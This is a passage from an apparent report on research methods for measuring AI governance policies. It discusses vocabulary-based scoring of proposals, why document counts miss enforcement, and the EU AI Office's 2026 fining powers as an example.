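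Researchers can also score a text by its overall vocabulary instead of counting single phrases. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) developed a tool that measures how strongly a policy emphasises five aims. It puts "safety and security" in one category and "national security" in another, which is useful for studying the British renaming because "security" could belong in either. Carvão and colleagues do not claim that the tool can show whether a policy works.

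None of these methods can measure enforcement. Hung and colleagues included proposals as well as laws, and left out most general laws that also apply to AI, such as those on discrimination. A count of documents could therefore include the 2024 proposal for quarterly reports from AI developers, which never took effect, but miss a court case against an employer that used a biased hiring program. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that officials may not apply a policy as written.

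To study enforcement, researchers would need records of inspections, fines, staffing and access to models, which could lead to different conclusions than official language would. In 2026, for example, the European Commission promoted the Digital Omnibus as a way to boost innovation and competitiveness. A count of words in its announcements might have suggested weaker control of frontier models, but that August its AI Office gained the power to fine their developers and began sending them formal requests for information.
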